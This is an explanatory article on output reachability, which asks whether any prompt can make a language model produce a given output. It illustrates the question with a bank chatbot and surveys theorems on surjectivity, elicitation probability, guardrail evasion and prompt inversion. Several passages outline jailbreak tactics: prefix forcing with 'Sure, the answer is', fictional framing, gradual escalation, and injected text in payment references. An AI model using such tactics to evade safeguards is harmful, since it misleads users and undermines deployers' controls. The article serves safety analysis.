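# Output reachability: whether any input can make a language model produce a given output, and what the answer shows about safety

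## What does it mean for an output to be reachable?

An output is reachable if at least one input, from a stated set of inputs, makes a language model produce it. For example, a bank's website might have a chat assistant that must never write "your transfer is approved", because only the payments system can approve a transfer and a customer who reads the sentence will believe it. Even if the bank tries a thousand customer messages and the sentence never appears, some other message that a customer could send might still produce it.

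Researchers study whether an output is reachable using search algorithms and mathematical proofs, which give answers of very different strength. Readers can also easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another, so the definitions need some care.

### From prompt to response

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the text "So long and thanks for", after which the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your", and smaller values to the rest of its vocabulary. To generate text, the software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end. The text the user supplies at the start is called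 the prompt.

The software can pick the next token by sampling, which means drawing it at random according to the probabilities, so "the" follows about a third of the time. It can also use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, here "all". As a setting called temperature falls towards zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Theorists like greedy decoding because it gives each prompt exactly one response, which makes the model an ordinary function from prompts to responses.

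In practice, users who set the temperature to zero still get different responses to the same prompt. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, the main cause is that the server's load varies. The number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the totals. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen.

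### The reachable set

The formal definition used here comes from Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?* They divide what the model reads into two parts. One is a text x₀ that the person steering the model cannot change. The other is a sequence u of at most k tokens, which that person chooses freely. An output y is reachable from x₀ if some choice of u leads the model, under greedy decoding, to produce y. All such outputs together form the reachable set:

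R^k(x₀) = { y : for some u of at most k tokens, the model's greedy response to u and x₀ together is y }

In the bank example, x₀ is the bank's standing instructions to the assistant and u is the customer's message. Bhargava and colleagues mostly place u before x₀, but they treat the order as a design choice. They call a model controllable if, for every starting text, the reachable set contains every possible output. Because this property is very demanding, their experiments use a statistical version, which requires that at most a fraction ε of the targets in a dataset of starting texts and targets lie outside the reachable set for prompts of length k.

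An output counts as reached only if the model itself generates it. The user and the model write to the same sequence of tokens, so without this rule a user could reach any output by typing it. For example, a customer who types "your transfer is approved" into the chat box hasn't shown that the assistant can be made to say it.

The idea is much older than language models. In control theory, a state of a machine is reachable if some sequence of control inputs takes the machine there from its starting state. Engineers also work backwards from failures, such as a collision, to find which starting states lead to them. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies this backward method, already used for autonomous vehicles and aircraft, to language models, with harmful responses as the failures. The discrete counterpart in program verification is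 to check whether a program can get from some permitted starting state to one that violates its specification. Computer scientists were checking communication protocols this way in the 1970s. Language models also move in discrete steps, but their state is unusual because it grows by one token at each step. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) dates the rapid convergence of control theory and language models to 2023 and after.

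An early attempt, *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023), considered only "meaningful sentences", roughly anything one could assemble from pieces of text on the Internet. Almost all token sequences are gibberish, and the researchers wanted to know where a chatbot could be led by things a person might say. They argue that a user can steer a well-trained chatbot to any meaningful state. This argument assumes that every sentence has some input that leads to it, which they call the most fragile element of their analysis.

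Bhargava and colleagues object that the restriction to meaningful sentences excludes unusual inputs and outputs, which makes the results hard to use in practice. The objection seems right for safety, since an attacker doesn't have to write meaningful sentences. Soatto and colleagues acknowledge that their account cannot predict the reachable set of a model given gibberish. But if the bank were worried only about honest customers, meaningful sentences would be close to the right set to study.

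### Existence and probability

Write X for the input set, meaning all the inputs the claim is about, and T for the target, which may be one exact string or every response that fits a description. Write M(x) for the greedy response to x. Reachability under greedy decoding is then the question:

Is there an x in X such that M(x) is in T?

An input that makes the answer yes is an eliciting input. But many deployed assistants sample, and the same message may bring up the forbidden sentence today and not tomorrow. For this case Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of an input:

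p(x) = the probability that one sampled response to x is in T

It would be useless to ask whether p(x) is above zero for some x. Plain sampling leaves every token some chance, however small, so every string has a positive probability after every prompt. The question needs a threshold τ:

Is there an x in X such that p(x) ≥ τ?

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study something else. They take a probability distribution D over inputs, such as the messages that customers ordinarily send, and try to estimate:

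the probability that M(x) is in T, when x comes at random from D

Nobody is looking for trouble in this last case. The input arrives by chance.

Whether a message produces a given output can depend on whether the model uses greedy decoding or sampling, and the difference can go in either direction. Suppose that on some message the assistant almost always begins "your transfer is", and then gives "pending" a probability of 0.45 and "approved" 0.40. Greedy decoding never produces the target "your transfer is approved" from this message, while sampling produces it about two times in five. Conversely, if each token in a twenty-token greedy response had probability 0.6, the chance that sampling reproduces the response word for word is 0.6^20, or about 4 in 100,000.

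If an exact sequence of tokens has an elicitation probability above one half, greedy decoding also produces it. Each token must have had a probability above one half given the tokens before it, so each was the most probable choice. This does not necessarily hold when the target is any output that fits a description, because many different wordings can share the probability.

Worst-case assurance depends on whether any input exists that produces the output, either under greedy decoding or with a probability above some threshold. The output's probability over ordinary inputs can be one in a trillion even when a short message produces it every time, because customers do not send that message by accident. Once somebody finds the message and posts it on a forum, D no longer describes what customers send, and the old estimate is out of date. Wu and Hilton say they care about rare inputs because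 a shift in the distribution, especially one that an adversary chooses, can make them much more likely.

The ordinary probability matters because models receive so many messages. If each message has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the sentence, then over three million messages the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^3,000,000, or about 95%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) starts from the same observation, that improbable outputs eventually become certain when a model is used on a large scale.

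### What the bank has to specify

A bank can't answer whether its assistant can write "your transfer is approved" until it specifies the input set, the target output and the decoding rule. If it relies on a search, it also has to state the search budget.

Suppose the first version of the assistant has no text box, only twelve buttons with fixed questions such as "Where is my card?" The input set then has twelve members. With greedy decoding on, staff press each button and read the twelve responses, which takes five minutes. None contains the sentence. Because they have tested every input, this proves that the sentence is unreachable.

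The next month the bank adds a text box that accepts messages of up to 1,000 tokens. A customer writes, "Translate into English: su transferencia está aprobada." The assistant replies with the forbidden sentence. The model and its instructions haven't changed, but the sentence is now reachable because the input set has grown. Adding inputs to the set can never make a reachable output unreachable.

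Input sets also grow in ways that are easy to overlook. If the assistant can read a customer's account history, a stranger can write part of the input by sending the customer one cent with a carefully worded payment reference. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* that the input space grows exponentially with the number of turns in a conversation.

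A translation is not an approval, so the exact string was the wrong target for the bank. A better one would be "any response that tells the customer that a transfer of theirs has gone through". This excludes the translation and includes "All done, the money is on its way", which the exact string missed. But a person or program now has to decide which responses fit. Huang and colleagues formalise this as a rubric, a function that returns 1 or 0 for a whole conversation, and allow either an ordinary program or another language model to act as the judge. Any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the answer about reachability.

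The decoding rule alone can change whether an input elicits an output. If a message gives "pending" a probability of 0.45 and "approved" 0.40, greedy decoding picks "pending", so the message does not elicit "approved". Under sampling with a threshold of 0.1, it does, because 0.40 is above the threshold.

The search budget does not affect whether an output is reachable, but it does affect how strongly a failed search suggests that the output is unreachable. When the search procedure of Bhargava and colleagues runs out of attempts, it returns the message "Failed to establish reachability". This wording is accurate because an input that the procedure did not try might still produce the output.

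For the simplest method, random sampling, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, work out what a given budget buys. Sort the possible outputs into N categories, and choose a distribution over inputs. To observe, with confidence 1 − δ, every category whose probability is at least p, one needs at least N samples and at least

ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

of them. With two categories (the assistant announces an approval or it does not), 95% confidence and p at one in a hundred, this comes to 368 conversations. With p at one in a million it comes to about 3.7 million. The guarantee stops at p. An output that is rarer than p under the chosen distribution can escape the sample altogether and still be reachable. The result therefore tells the bank about the customers it sampled from, and much less about someone who composes messages with the sentence in mind.

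### Why nobody can try everything

Staff could test all twelve buttons, but they could not test every prompt that fits in the text box. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, possible ten-token prompts. A machine that tested a billion every second would need about 3 × 10^30 years to get through them. For messages of 1,000 tokens, the count is about 10^4,699. Soatto and colleagues estimate that the models of 2023 had 10^30,000 or more possible full-length contexts, and remark that exhaustive search is trivial in theory and impossible in practice. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) accordingly treat finding a prompt as a search through an exponentially large space.

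Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, study whether a network is surjective, meaning that every output comes from some input. They note that proving an input exists does not guarantee that anyone can find it with a feasible amount of computation.

### Searching from inside, enclosing from outside

When a search finds an input that produces a given output, it confirms that the output is in the reachable set. Anyone who has the model, the input and the decoding rule can check this by running the model. The set may also contain outputs the search hasn't found, so the search gives a lower bound on what the set contains.

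We can prove that a target output is unreachable by constructing an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable output and possibly others. If the target is outside this set, no input in the input set can produce it, including inputs nobody has tried.

A simple function illustrates how to show whether an output is reachable. Let f(x) = x(1 − x), where x can be any number from 0 to 1. Since f(0.1) = 0.09 and f(0.5) = 0.25, both 0.09 and 0.25 are reachable. Testing individual values can't show that 2 is unreachable, because there are infinitely many to test. But x and 1 − x both lie between 0 and 1, so their product does too, which rules out 2 for every input.

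A target of 0.7 is also unreachable, because f never exceeds 0.25, but this crude enclosure cannot exclude it because it lies between 0 and 1. Splitting the inputs at 0.5 gives a tighter enclosure. On the lower half, x is at most 0.5 and 1 − x is at most 1, so the product is at most 0.5, and the upper half gives the same bound. The enclosure is now the range from 0 to 0.5, which proves that 0.7 is unreachable but takes twice as much computation. Excluding a target of 0.3 would require finer splitting.

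Bhargava and colleagues use prompt searches to show that a language model can produce certain outputs, and they prove a theorem that rules out others for a single attention layer, one component of such a model. If no search has found an input that produces an output and no proof has ruled one out, we don't know whether the output is reachable. Whether the bank's sentence is reachable can remain unknown in this way for a long time.

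## Can every output be reached by some input?

Whether every output can be reached depends mostly on the decoding rule and on what counts as an input. Under plain sampling, every output is possible after every prompt, so knowing that an output is reachable doesn't help the bank. Under greedy decoding, a simple counting argument shows that most long strings are unreachable, but no general theorem determines whether a short string such as "your transfer is approved" can be reached.

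### Counting prompts

If the vocabulary has |V| tokens, there are |V|^k prompts of k tokens, and under greedy decoding they have at most |V|^k different responses between them. But there are |V|^m strings of m tokens. When m is larger than k, the prompts can reach at most this fraction of the strings:

|V|^k / |V|^m = |V|^(k−m)

With a vocabulary of 50,000, ten-token prompts reach at most one in 50,000 of the eleven-token strings and about one in 10^47 of the twenty-token strings. Including shorter prompts hardly changes these figures.

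Longer prompts raise the limit but don't remove it. The prompt and response usually share a context window, the largest number of tokens the model can read at once. A response that fills more than half the window leaves room only for a prompt shorter than itself, so most responses of that length have no prompt that produces them.

The count doesn't identify the unreachable strings, which could all be gibberish. It also doesn't show that the bank's sentence is unreachable, because that sentence is only a few tokens long and a customer's message can have 1,000. If a model reliably copies text on request, a prompt that contains a string and a few words of instruction will reach that string, so the prompt needs to be only slightly longer than the output.

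### A theorem about vectors

Jiang and Haghtalab prove a positive result by replacing tokens with vectors, which are lists of numbers. A language model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The output vector at the last position determines the probabilities of the next token. Jiang and Haghtalab ask whether the stack can produce every possible vector when the input vectors can be chosen freely.

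In a transformer, the design behind most language models, a layer typically normalises its input, computes something from the result, and adds this to the original input:

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

Here LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, and f is the function the layer has learned. Engineers call this arrangement pre-layer normalisation. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that g is surjective for every continuous f. This holds because normalisation limits how much the layer can add, however large x is.

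This is easy to see with single numbers instead of vectors. Suppose the layer always adds something between −3 and 3 to its input x, and the target output is 10. At x = 7 the output is at most 10, and at x = 13 it is at least 10. The output changes continuously with x, so it must equal 10 for some x from 7 to 13.

For longer vectors the proof needs Brouwer's fixed point theorem. According to this theorem, if a continuous function sends every point of a solid ball to a point of the same ball, it leaves at least one point where it was. For a target vector y, the proof then goes as follows:

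1. LN(x) always lies within a ball of fixed size. A continuous f is bounded on that ball, so f(LN(x)) never has a length above some number M.
2. Define a new function F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). The length of F(x) is at most the length of y plus M.
3. Take a ball around zero whose radius is the length of y plus M plus 1. F sends every point of this ball to a point of the same ball, so by Brouwer's theorem there is a point x* with F(x*) = x*.
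4. Written out, this means x* = y − f(LN(x*)). Moving the last term to the other side gives x* + f(LN(x*)) = y, which is g(x*) = y.

Applying one surjective function after another gives a surjective function, so the result extends from one layer to the whole stack. It also extends to sequences, so some choice of input vectors produces any desired output vectors at all positions. The argument still works when the text at the start is fixed, like the bank's instructions, because one can solve for the remaining positions one at a time. Jiang and Haghtalab use this method in a related proof about robot controllers.

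Adding the original input is essential. Attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer, is not surjective on its own for a sizeable range of parameter settings. The same is true of a simple two-layer network whose hidden units never go negative. If all weights leading to one of its output numbers are positive, that number can't fall below a fixed value.

Because f can be any continuous function, safety training cannot stop these layers from being surjective. But the theorem also applies to a network with random weights, and even a function that returns its input unchanged is surjective. We can therefore infer little from surjectivity about what a particular model is likely to write.

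### From vectors back to tokens

The bank's customers type tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000, each position can hold only 50,000 of the infinitely many possible vectors. There is no reason to expect x* to be one of them. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems don't directly apply to attacks through prompts, and their demonstration on the language model GPT-2 also uses freely chosen vectors. They still take surjectivity as further evidence that safety training alone is not a sufficient defence. That may well be true of chatbots, but the theorem is weak evidence for it when the input is text.

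The theorem applies more directly to systems with continuous inputs. Diffusion models, for example, generate an image by gradually transforming random noise. When the transformation adds no further randomness, almost every such model can produce any image from some starting noise, so a person who controls the noise could in principle make the model produce any image.

Generating more than one token creates a second difficulty, which Jiang and Haghtalab examine in Theorem B.3, still in the space of vectors. The model reads a prompt and produces a vector b₁ at the last position. The software appends b₁ to the prompt, and the model produces a second vector b₂. Each layer can change the vector at a position only by a limited amount, so the whole stack can change it by at most some constant C. Since b₂ starts out as b₁, the distance between them is at most C. No prompt, even of freely chosen vectors,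 makes the model produce b₁ = 0 followed by a b₂ longer than C. Two-step generation is therefore not surjective, because of the same limit on each layer that made a single step surjective.

This doesn't prove that any sentence is unreachable. A chatbot feeds back the embedding of the token it has chosen, whereas the model in the theorem feeds back b₁ itself. Many vectors also lead to the same token, so a model that can't produce a certain pair of vectors may still be able to produce every pair of tokens.

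### Tokens that never come first

Some single tokens can be unreachable under greedy decoding because of how the model chooses each token. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector h, and its score is the inner product b·h, where b is the model's last vector. To compute the inner product, the model multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score.

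Suppose each of these vectors is a single number, and h is 3 for "pending", 2 for "approved" and 1 for "declined". "Pending" has the highest score if b is positive, "declined" does if b is negative, and all three tie if b is zero. No prompt can give "approved" the highest score outright, but sampling can still produce it up to a third of the time.

The same thing happens in vectors with more entries whenever one token's vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors. Its score is then the same weighted average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. Linear programming on the table of token vectors can check for this without running any prompts. Jiang and Haghtalab give a simple condition that guarantees a token can be the greedy choice. If the token's vector h has a larger inner product with itself than with any other token's vector, then a long enough b in the direction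 of h makes that token the greedy choice. "Approved" fails this test, since 2 × 2 is less than 2 × 3.

Even this would not protect the bank, because most vocabularies contain word fragments as well as words. The model might spell out "approved" in two or three smaller tokens, and the customer would read the same sentence.

A token that is merely improbable is often easy to reach. Bhargava and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. They tested three open models, the largest with 40 billion parameters. The actual next token in the passage was reachable at least 97% of the time, and the 75 tokens the model initially ranked highest were reachable at least 85% of the time. Some of the lowest-ranked tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. The experiment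 targeted only single tokens, whereas producing a given sentence requires the model to select several specific tokens in a row.

### How far a short prompt can push

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a prompt can change the output of a single attention head, one of the many units that carry out attention in a transformer. A head outputs a weighted average of vectors that it computes from the tokens it reads. If part of the text is fixed, the tokens a user adds can shift this average only as far as the weights and sizes of their vectors allow.

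For example, suppose the fixed text has a total weight of 100 and no added token can have a weight above 2. Ten added tokens then have at most a sixth of the total weight, 20 out of 120. An output that requires them to have half the weight in the average is unreachable. The actual bound depends on the singular values of the head's parameter matrices, which measure how much each matrix can stretch a vector.

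The theorem gives a necessary condition, so an output that violates it is unreachable for that head, but an output that satisfies it may be unreachable too. The theorem is also hard to extend to a whole model, because a transformer has many heads in many layers, and each layer adds its result to a vector that bypasses the heads. A bound on one head therefore doesn't rule out any sentence as an output of the model.

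*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) uses a medical example to show that prompts also limit how much a user can tell the model. A patient's pain can be any number from 0 to 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. Patients within the same band of width 0.1 give the same report and get the same answer, even though the right treatment differs slightly between them. The best the model can do is aim for the middle of the band, and more training data won't remove the remaining error.

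This result concerns the average quality of the answers. Every answer might still be reachable, since the difficulty is that the patient can't convey which one is right. Mguni and colleagues derive a second source of unavoidable error from safety rules that confine the model to a set of permitted outputs. They assume that these rules hold for every input, which is what the bank wants to prove.

### Why longer prompts can bring out rare behaviour

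A bank cares more about a kind of behaviour than about one exact string. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) argue that if a model has any tendency towards a bad behaviour, some prompt will bring it out. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for the behaviour in question and rates a model by its average score.

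The framework treats the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The number α is the prior weight of the bad component. Training that makes the model safer lowers α, but the theorem still applies as long as α stays above zero.

A prompt changes the weights in the way evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. In the bank's case, P₋ might resemble a careless clerk who confirms every transfer, and P₊ a careful one who checks first. If a prompt begins with sentences that the careless clerk would be much more likely to write, the model's continuation will resemble the careless clerk more. If each sentence is e (about 2.7) times as likely under P₋ as under P₊, the odds after n sentences are:

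α / (1 − α) × e^n

Suppose α is 0.001, so the odds start at 1 to 999. Seven sentences multiply the odds by about 1,097, which raises the careless clerk's weight to 52%, and ten sentences raise it to about 96%. If α were a thousand times smaller, at one in a million, it would take fourteen sentences to pass even odds, only twice as many.

Wolf and colleagues require that, after any prompt, a sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of the odds by more than some fixed β on average, though individual sentences can have different effects. In the example β is about 1. If it were 2, four sentences would be enough instead of seven. They suggest that safety training can backfire, because it lowers α but may also sharpen the contrast between good and bad behaviour, which raises β and shortens the prompt an attacker needs. They also find that an attacker needs more text in a conversation than in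 a single prompt, because the assistant's well-behaved replies shift the odds back.

The argument depends heavily on its assumptions about the two components. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but the argument requires P₋ to remain badly behaved and distinguishable from P₊ after every possible prompt. A model might write "your transfer is approved" once in a million responses simply because sampling leaves every token a small chance. The sentence then has a positive probability, but the model need not have a persistent, badly behaved component for a prompt to amplify.

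The assumption that a prompt works as evidence is also doubtful for chat assistants. In the mixture, the prompt and the response come from the same source, so the prompt is evidence of which source that is. But a developer can train an assistant to treat the customer's words as someone else's. Ten sentences in the style of a careless clerk would then show only that the customer writes like one. Attacks in which a user asks the model to play a character suggest that models often don't fully separate the user's words from their own, and Wolf and colleagues cite such attacks in support of their theory. The theorem doesn't establish whether the bank's own assistant fits the assumptions.

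The behaviour is also unreachable from the bank's input set if the shortest prompt that works is longer than the text box allows. Wolf and colleagues propose limiting the length of interactions as a safeguard.

### Does every set of guardrails have a prompt that defeats it?

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a broader claim. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) presents a proof that every policy for blocking undesirable prompts can be evaded. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. NIST announced the proof in June 2026 and reported Vassilev's conclusion that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

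The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses a version due to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. Take a prompt x from the set that the policy blocks, and consider this statement:

Every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, but infinitely many prompts are blocked, because one can always pad a blocked prompt with harmless words. So the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

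A program could go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, in order of length, until it finds a proof of the statement for some x, and then output that x. Only the number n changes between versions of this program, and writing down a million takes just 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, a program of 10,020 bits would output a string that supposedly requires more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the program never finds a proof. For large n, then, the statement can't be proved for any prompt, even though it is true of many.

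This much is sound, but it doesn't follow that some prompt gets past the guardrails. The unprovable truth is that no short program produces x. A guardrail can block x without a proof of this, and in the article's own proof, x is one of the prompts that the policy blocks. Vassilev's conclusion needs a further step connecting the missing proof to a failure of the guardrail, and the article doesn't supply one.

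Suppose the bank tests the claim with a filter, a separate program that deletes any response containing the exact words "your transfer is approved" before the customer sees it. No prompt can defeat this single rule. Chaitin's theorem still applies to the prompts and programs involved, but it has no effect on the filter. Vassilev's framework explicitly includes systems that check the response instead of the prompt, so this counterexample falls within its scope. The filter would miss a paraphrase such as "All done, the money is on its way". The argument from Chaitin's theorem doesn't prove that every practical guardrail against a broadly described behaviour has gaps, though that may be true.

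Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept only finitely many prompts. One of the proof's two cases doesn't establish the theorem. In that case, every blocked prompt has a program of at most n bits, so the statement about program length is false for all of them. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because no checker can prove the statement, but the theorem requires a statement that is true as well as unprovable.

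Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's work but looks at the safe cases. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Hasan proves that no fixed formal system can prove "this interaction complies with the policy and has complexity above n" once n is large enough, and concludes that some compliant interactions can't be certified. This conclusion has a similar gap, because a verifier that can't prove the claim about complexity may still be able to prove compliance. For example, a text search can confirm that a response doesn't contain the bank's sentence, however complex the response is.

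Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that a limit of this general kind does hold for AI agents that run programs. They count a program as dangerous if it computes the same thing as some known dangerous program. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always recognise such programs from their code, so no guardrail can block all of them and nothing else. A finite blacklist can't even block all of them, because each can be written in infinitely many ways.

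The words "and nothing else" matter because a guardrail can stop every dangerous program by blocking all programs, though it would then be useless. Short of that, a designer can accept more false alarms so that fewer dangerous programs get through. The result also assumes that programs have no limit on their running time or memory. Franco and Gershenson prove that firm limits on both make the safety question answerable in principle, though answering it often takes an impractical amount of computation.

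NIST draws on Vassilev's proof to recommend continually searching for new adversarial prompts, updating the guardrails when one is found, and preparing to recover quickly from attacks that succeed. The record of attacks alone is enough to justify this advice. Vassilev lists several kinds of attack that have worked, including fictional framing, obscure wording and conversations that escalate gradually.

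### Inputs that exist but are hard to find

Even a valid proof that an eliciting input exists may do little to help an attacker find it. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the point x* exists but doesn't show how to locate it. NIST points out that Vassilev's proof doesn't give a method of attack either. Wolf and colleagues come closest to giving one, since an attacker who can imitate the bad component can keep writing more sentences in its style.

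Jiang and Haghtalab distinguish two obstacles for the attacker: computation and knowledge of the target. Finding the input may be intractable in the worst case, but an attacker needs only a few successes, and Jiang and Haghtalab take the many working attacks as a sign that computation rarely stops people. Someone who wants an exact string also has to know it already, so making the model repeat a dangerous recipe reveals nothing new. This doesn't protect the bank, because anyone can type its four words, or robots, because an attacker may know exactly which movement would cause a collision.

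An attacker can sometimes elicit a target output while knowing only part of it. Many attacks on chatbots only try to make the model begin with a phrase such as "Sure, the answer is". The phrase contains no secret, but a model that has written it is more likely to continue with information the attacker didn't have.

Franco and Gershenson suggest measuring safety by how hard the easiest dangerous input is to construct. They score each program that outputs a given input by adding the program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, and the input's difficulty is the lowest score. A system is safe to level k if every dangerous input has a difficulty above k. Raising k by one means an attacker needs one more bit of program or twice as much running time. But the number of candidates a tester has to check grows exponentially with k, so Franco and Gershenson don't consider the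 measure very practical.

The measure also assumes an attacker who starts with nothing. By this standard, a random string of 1,000 tokens is very difficult to find, since writing it down takes about 15,600 bits. But an attacker with a copy of the model can use it to guide the search, and may find such a string with a short program and a few hours of computing.

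## Can an input be reconstructed from an output?

Researchers can often reconstruct a prompt from the probabilities a model computed after reading it, and they can reconstruct it exactly from the model's internal states. The text of a response is much weaker evidence, because many prompts can produce the same text.

"Prompt inversion" can mean recovering the input that actually produced an output, or finding any input that would produce it. Suppose a customer sends a bank a genuine screenshot in which the bank's assistant has written "your transfer is approved", with the customer's own message cropped out. The bank may want to recover that message, but it already knows the sentence is reachable because the assistant wrote it. If nobody has ever seen the assistant write the sentence, the bank instead wants to find any message that would produce it. Only this second task addresses whether the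 output is reachable.

The two tasks also have different criteria for success. Suppose the customer typed "has my rent gone through?" and the bank reconstructs "did my rent payment go through?" The bank has not recovered the original message, but if its version also makes the assistant write the sentence, that version is an eliciting input. Another reconstruction can differ from the original by only one word and fail to produce the sentence.

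### Training a model to guess the prompt

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, were the first to recover prompts directly from a language model's probabilities. They ran 2.33 million prompts through Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and recorded the probability that each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary would come next. They then trained a smaller language model, the inverter, to reconstruct each prompt from these probabilities. On prompts it had not seen in training, the inverter recovered 27% word for word.

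Reconstruction works because the probabilities of unlikely tokens carry a lot of information. Replacing one word of a prompt with a synonym may leave the most likely next token unchanged but slightly change thousands of tiny probabilities. Morris and colleagues made such replacements in 100 passages from Wikipedia and could still detect the change in the probabilities many words later.

A short piece of output text contains far less information about the prompt than the model's next-token probabilities do, and an enormous number of prompts could have led to it. An inverter, a model trained to reconstruct prompts, can only choose among them by guessing what people are likely to write. When Morris and colleagues trained one on sampled text instead of probabilities, it recovered no prompts exactly, though its guesses shared many words with the originals.

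Companies that sell access to a model often hide most of the probabilities, but some let users add a bonus to the score of a chosen token. Suppose "pending" has the highest score and a user adds a growing bonus to "approved". The bonus at which "approved" becomes the greedy choice equals the gap between the two scores. Repeating this for every token reveals the whole distribution but takes a very large number of queries.

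Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found a way to do this with far fewer probabilities. A model computes all its token scores from its last vector, which has many fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. Slightly more probabilities than the vector has entries are therefore enough to reconstruct it, up to a fixed linear transformation. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, that is about 4,600 probabilities instead of 100,277.

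The saving let Nazir and colleagues give their inverter the distributions at many successive tokens of the response. This helps because a model may not refer to some part of the prompt until later in its answer. The table gives the share of prompts recovered word for word from the chat version of Llama 2. The coding requests and the conversations with an assistant came from datasets not used to train the inverters.

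| What the inverter reads | Prompts like those in training | Coding requests | Conversations with an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities at one token (Morris and colleagues) | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Sampled responses (an earlier method that Nazir and colleagues tested) | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Probabilities at 64 tokens (Nazir and colleagues) | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

The method that reconstructs prompts from sampled responses needs about 64 responses per prompt. *PTP* (2026) reduces this to one by using a model trained to predict the previous token from the text that follows it.

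These rates depend heavily on the model and the kind of prompt. For the newer Llama 3, the best rate in Nazir and colleagues' tests was about 33%, even on prompts like those in training. Standing instructions like the bank's were much harder to recover than users' messages. An inverter trained on one model also did poorly on another, even a larger model from the same family.

Inverters are of limited use to a bank that has never seen its assistant produce the forbidden sentence. An inverter that reads probabilities needs the probabilities from the response the bank is trying to produce. One that reads text can take "your transfer is approved" as input, but it is trained to guess what a person probably typed. It may well return an ordinary question about a transfer, which the assistant answers in an ordinary way. The bank would have to run each guess to see whether it produces the sentence.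 Inversion can still be a useful start, and Li and colleagues use it as the first training stage for investigator models, which write prompts to elicit a chosen target.

### Different prompts give different internal states

An inverter sometimes fails, but the information it needs is almost certainly present inside the model. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts lead to different vectors at the last position with probability one when training starts from random parameters. A function that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective.

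A model with a single parameter θ shows why. Suppose one prompt leads to the state θ and another to the state θ². The two states are equal only if θ is 0 or 1, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being exactly either. The proof for transformers follows the same idea:

1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last vectors is a real-analytic function of the parameters, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume.
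2. For any two prompts, one can construct parameters that give them different vectors. The distance is therefore not zero everywhere.
3. Random starting parameters have probability zero of landing in a set of zero volume. Since the context window allows only finitely many prompts, this holds for all pairs at once.
4. A step of gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot squeeze a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume. Training therefore doesn't make two prompts collide.

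The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They found none among about five billion pairs of prompts, and rounding the parameters to as few as four bits didn't produce any either.

They also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the vectors at all positions of one layer. It can recover the tokens one at a time, from left to right, because the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Suppose the vocabulary is "a", "b" and "c", and the hidden prompt is "a b". The algorithm runs the model on each of the three tokens and finds that only "a" gives the observed first vector. It then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and finds that only "a b" gives the observed second vector.

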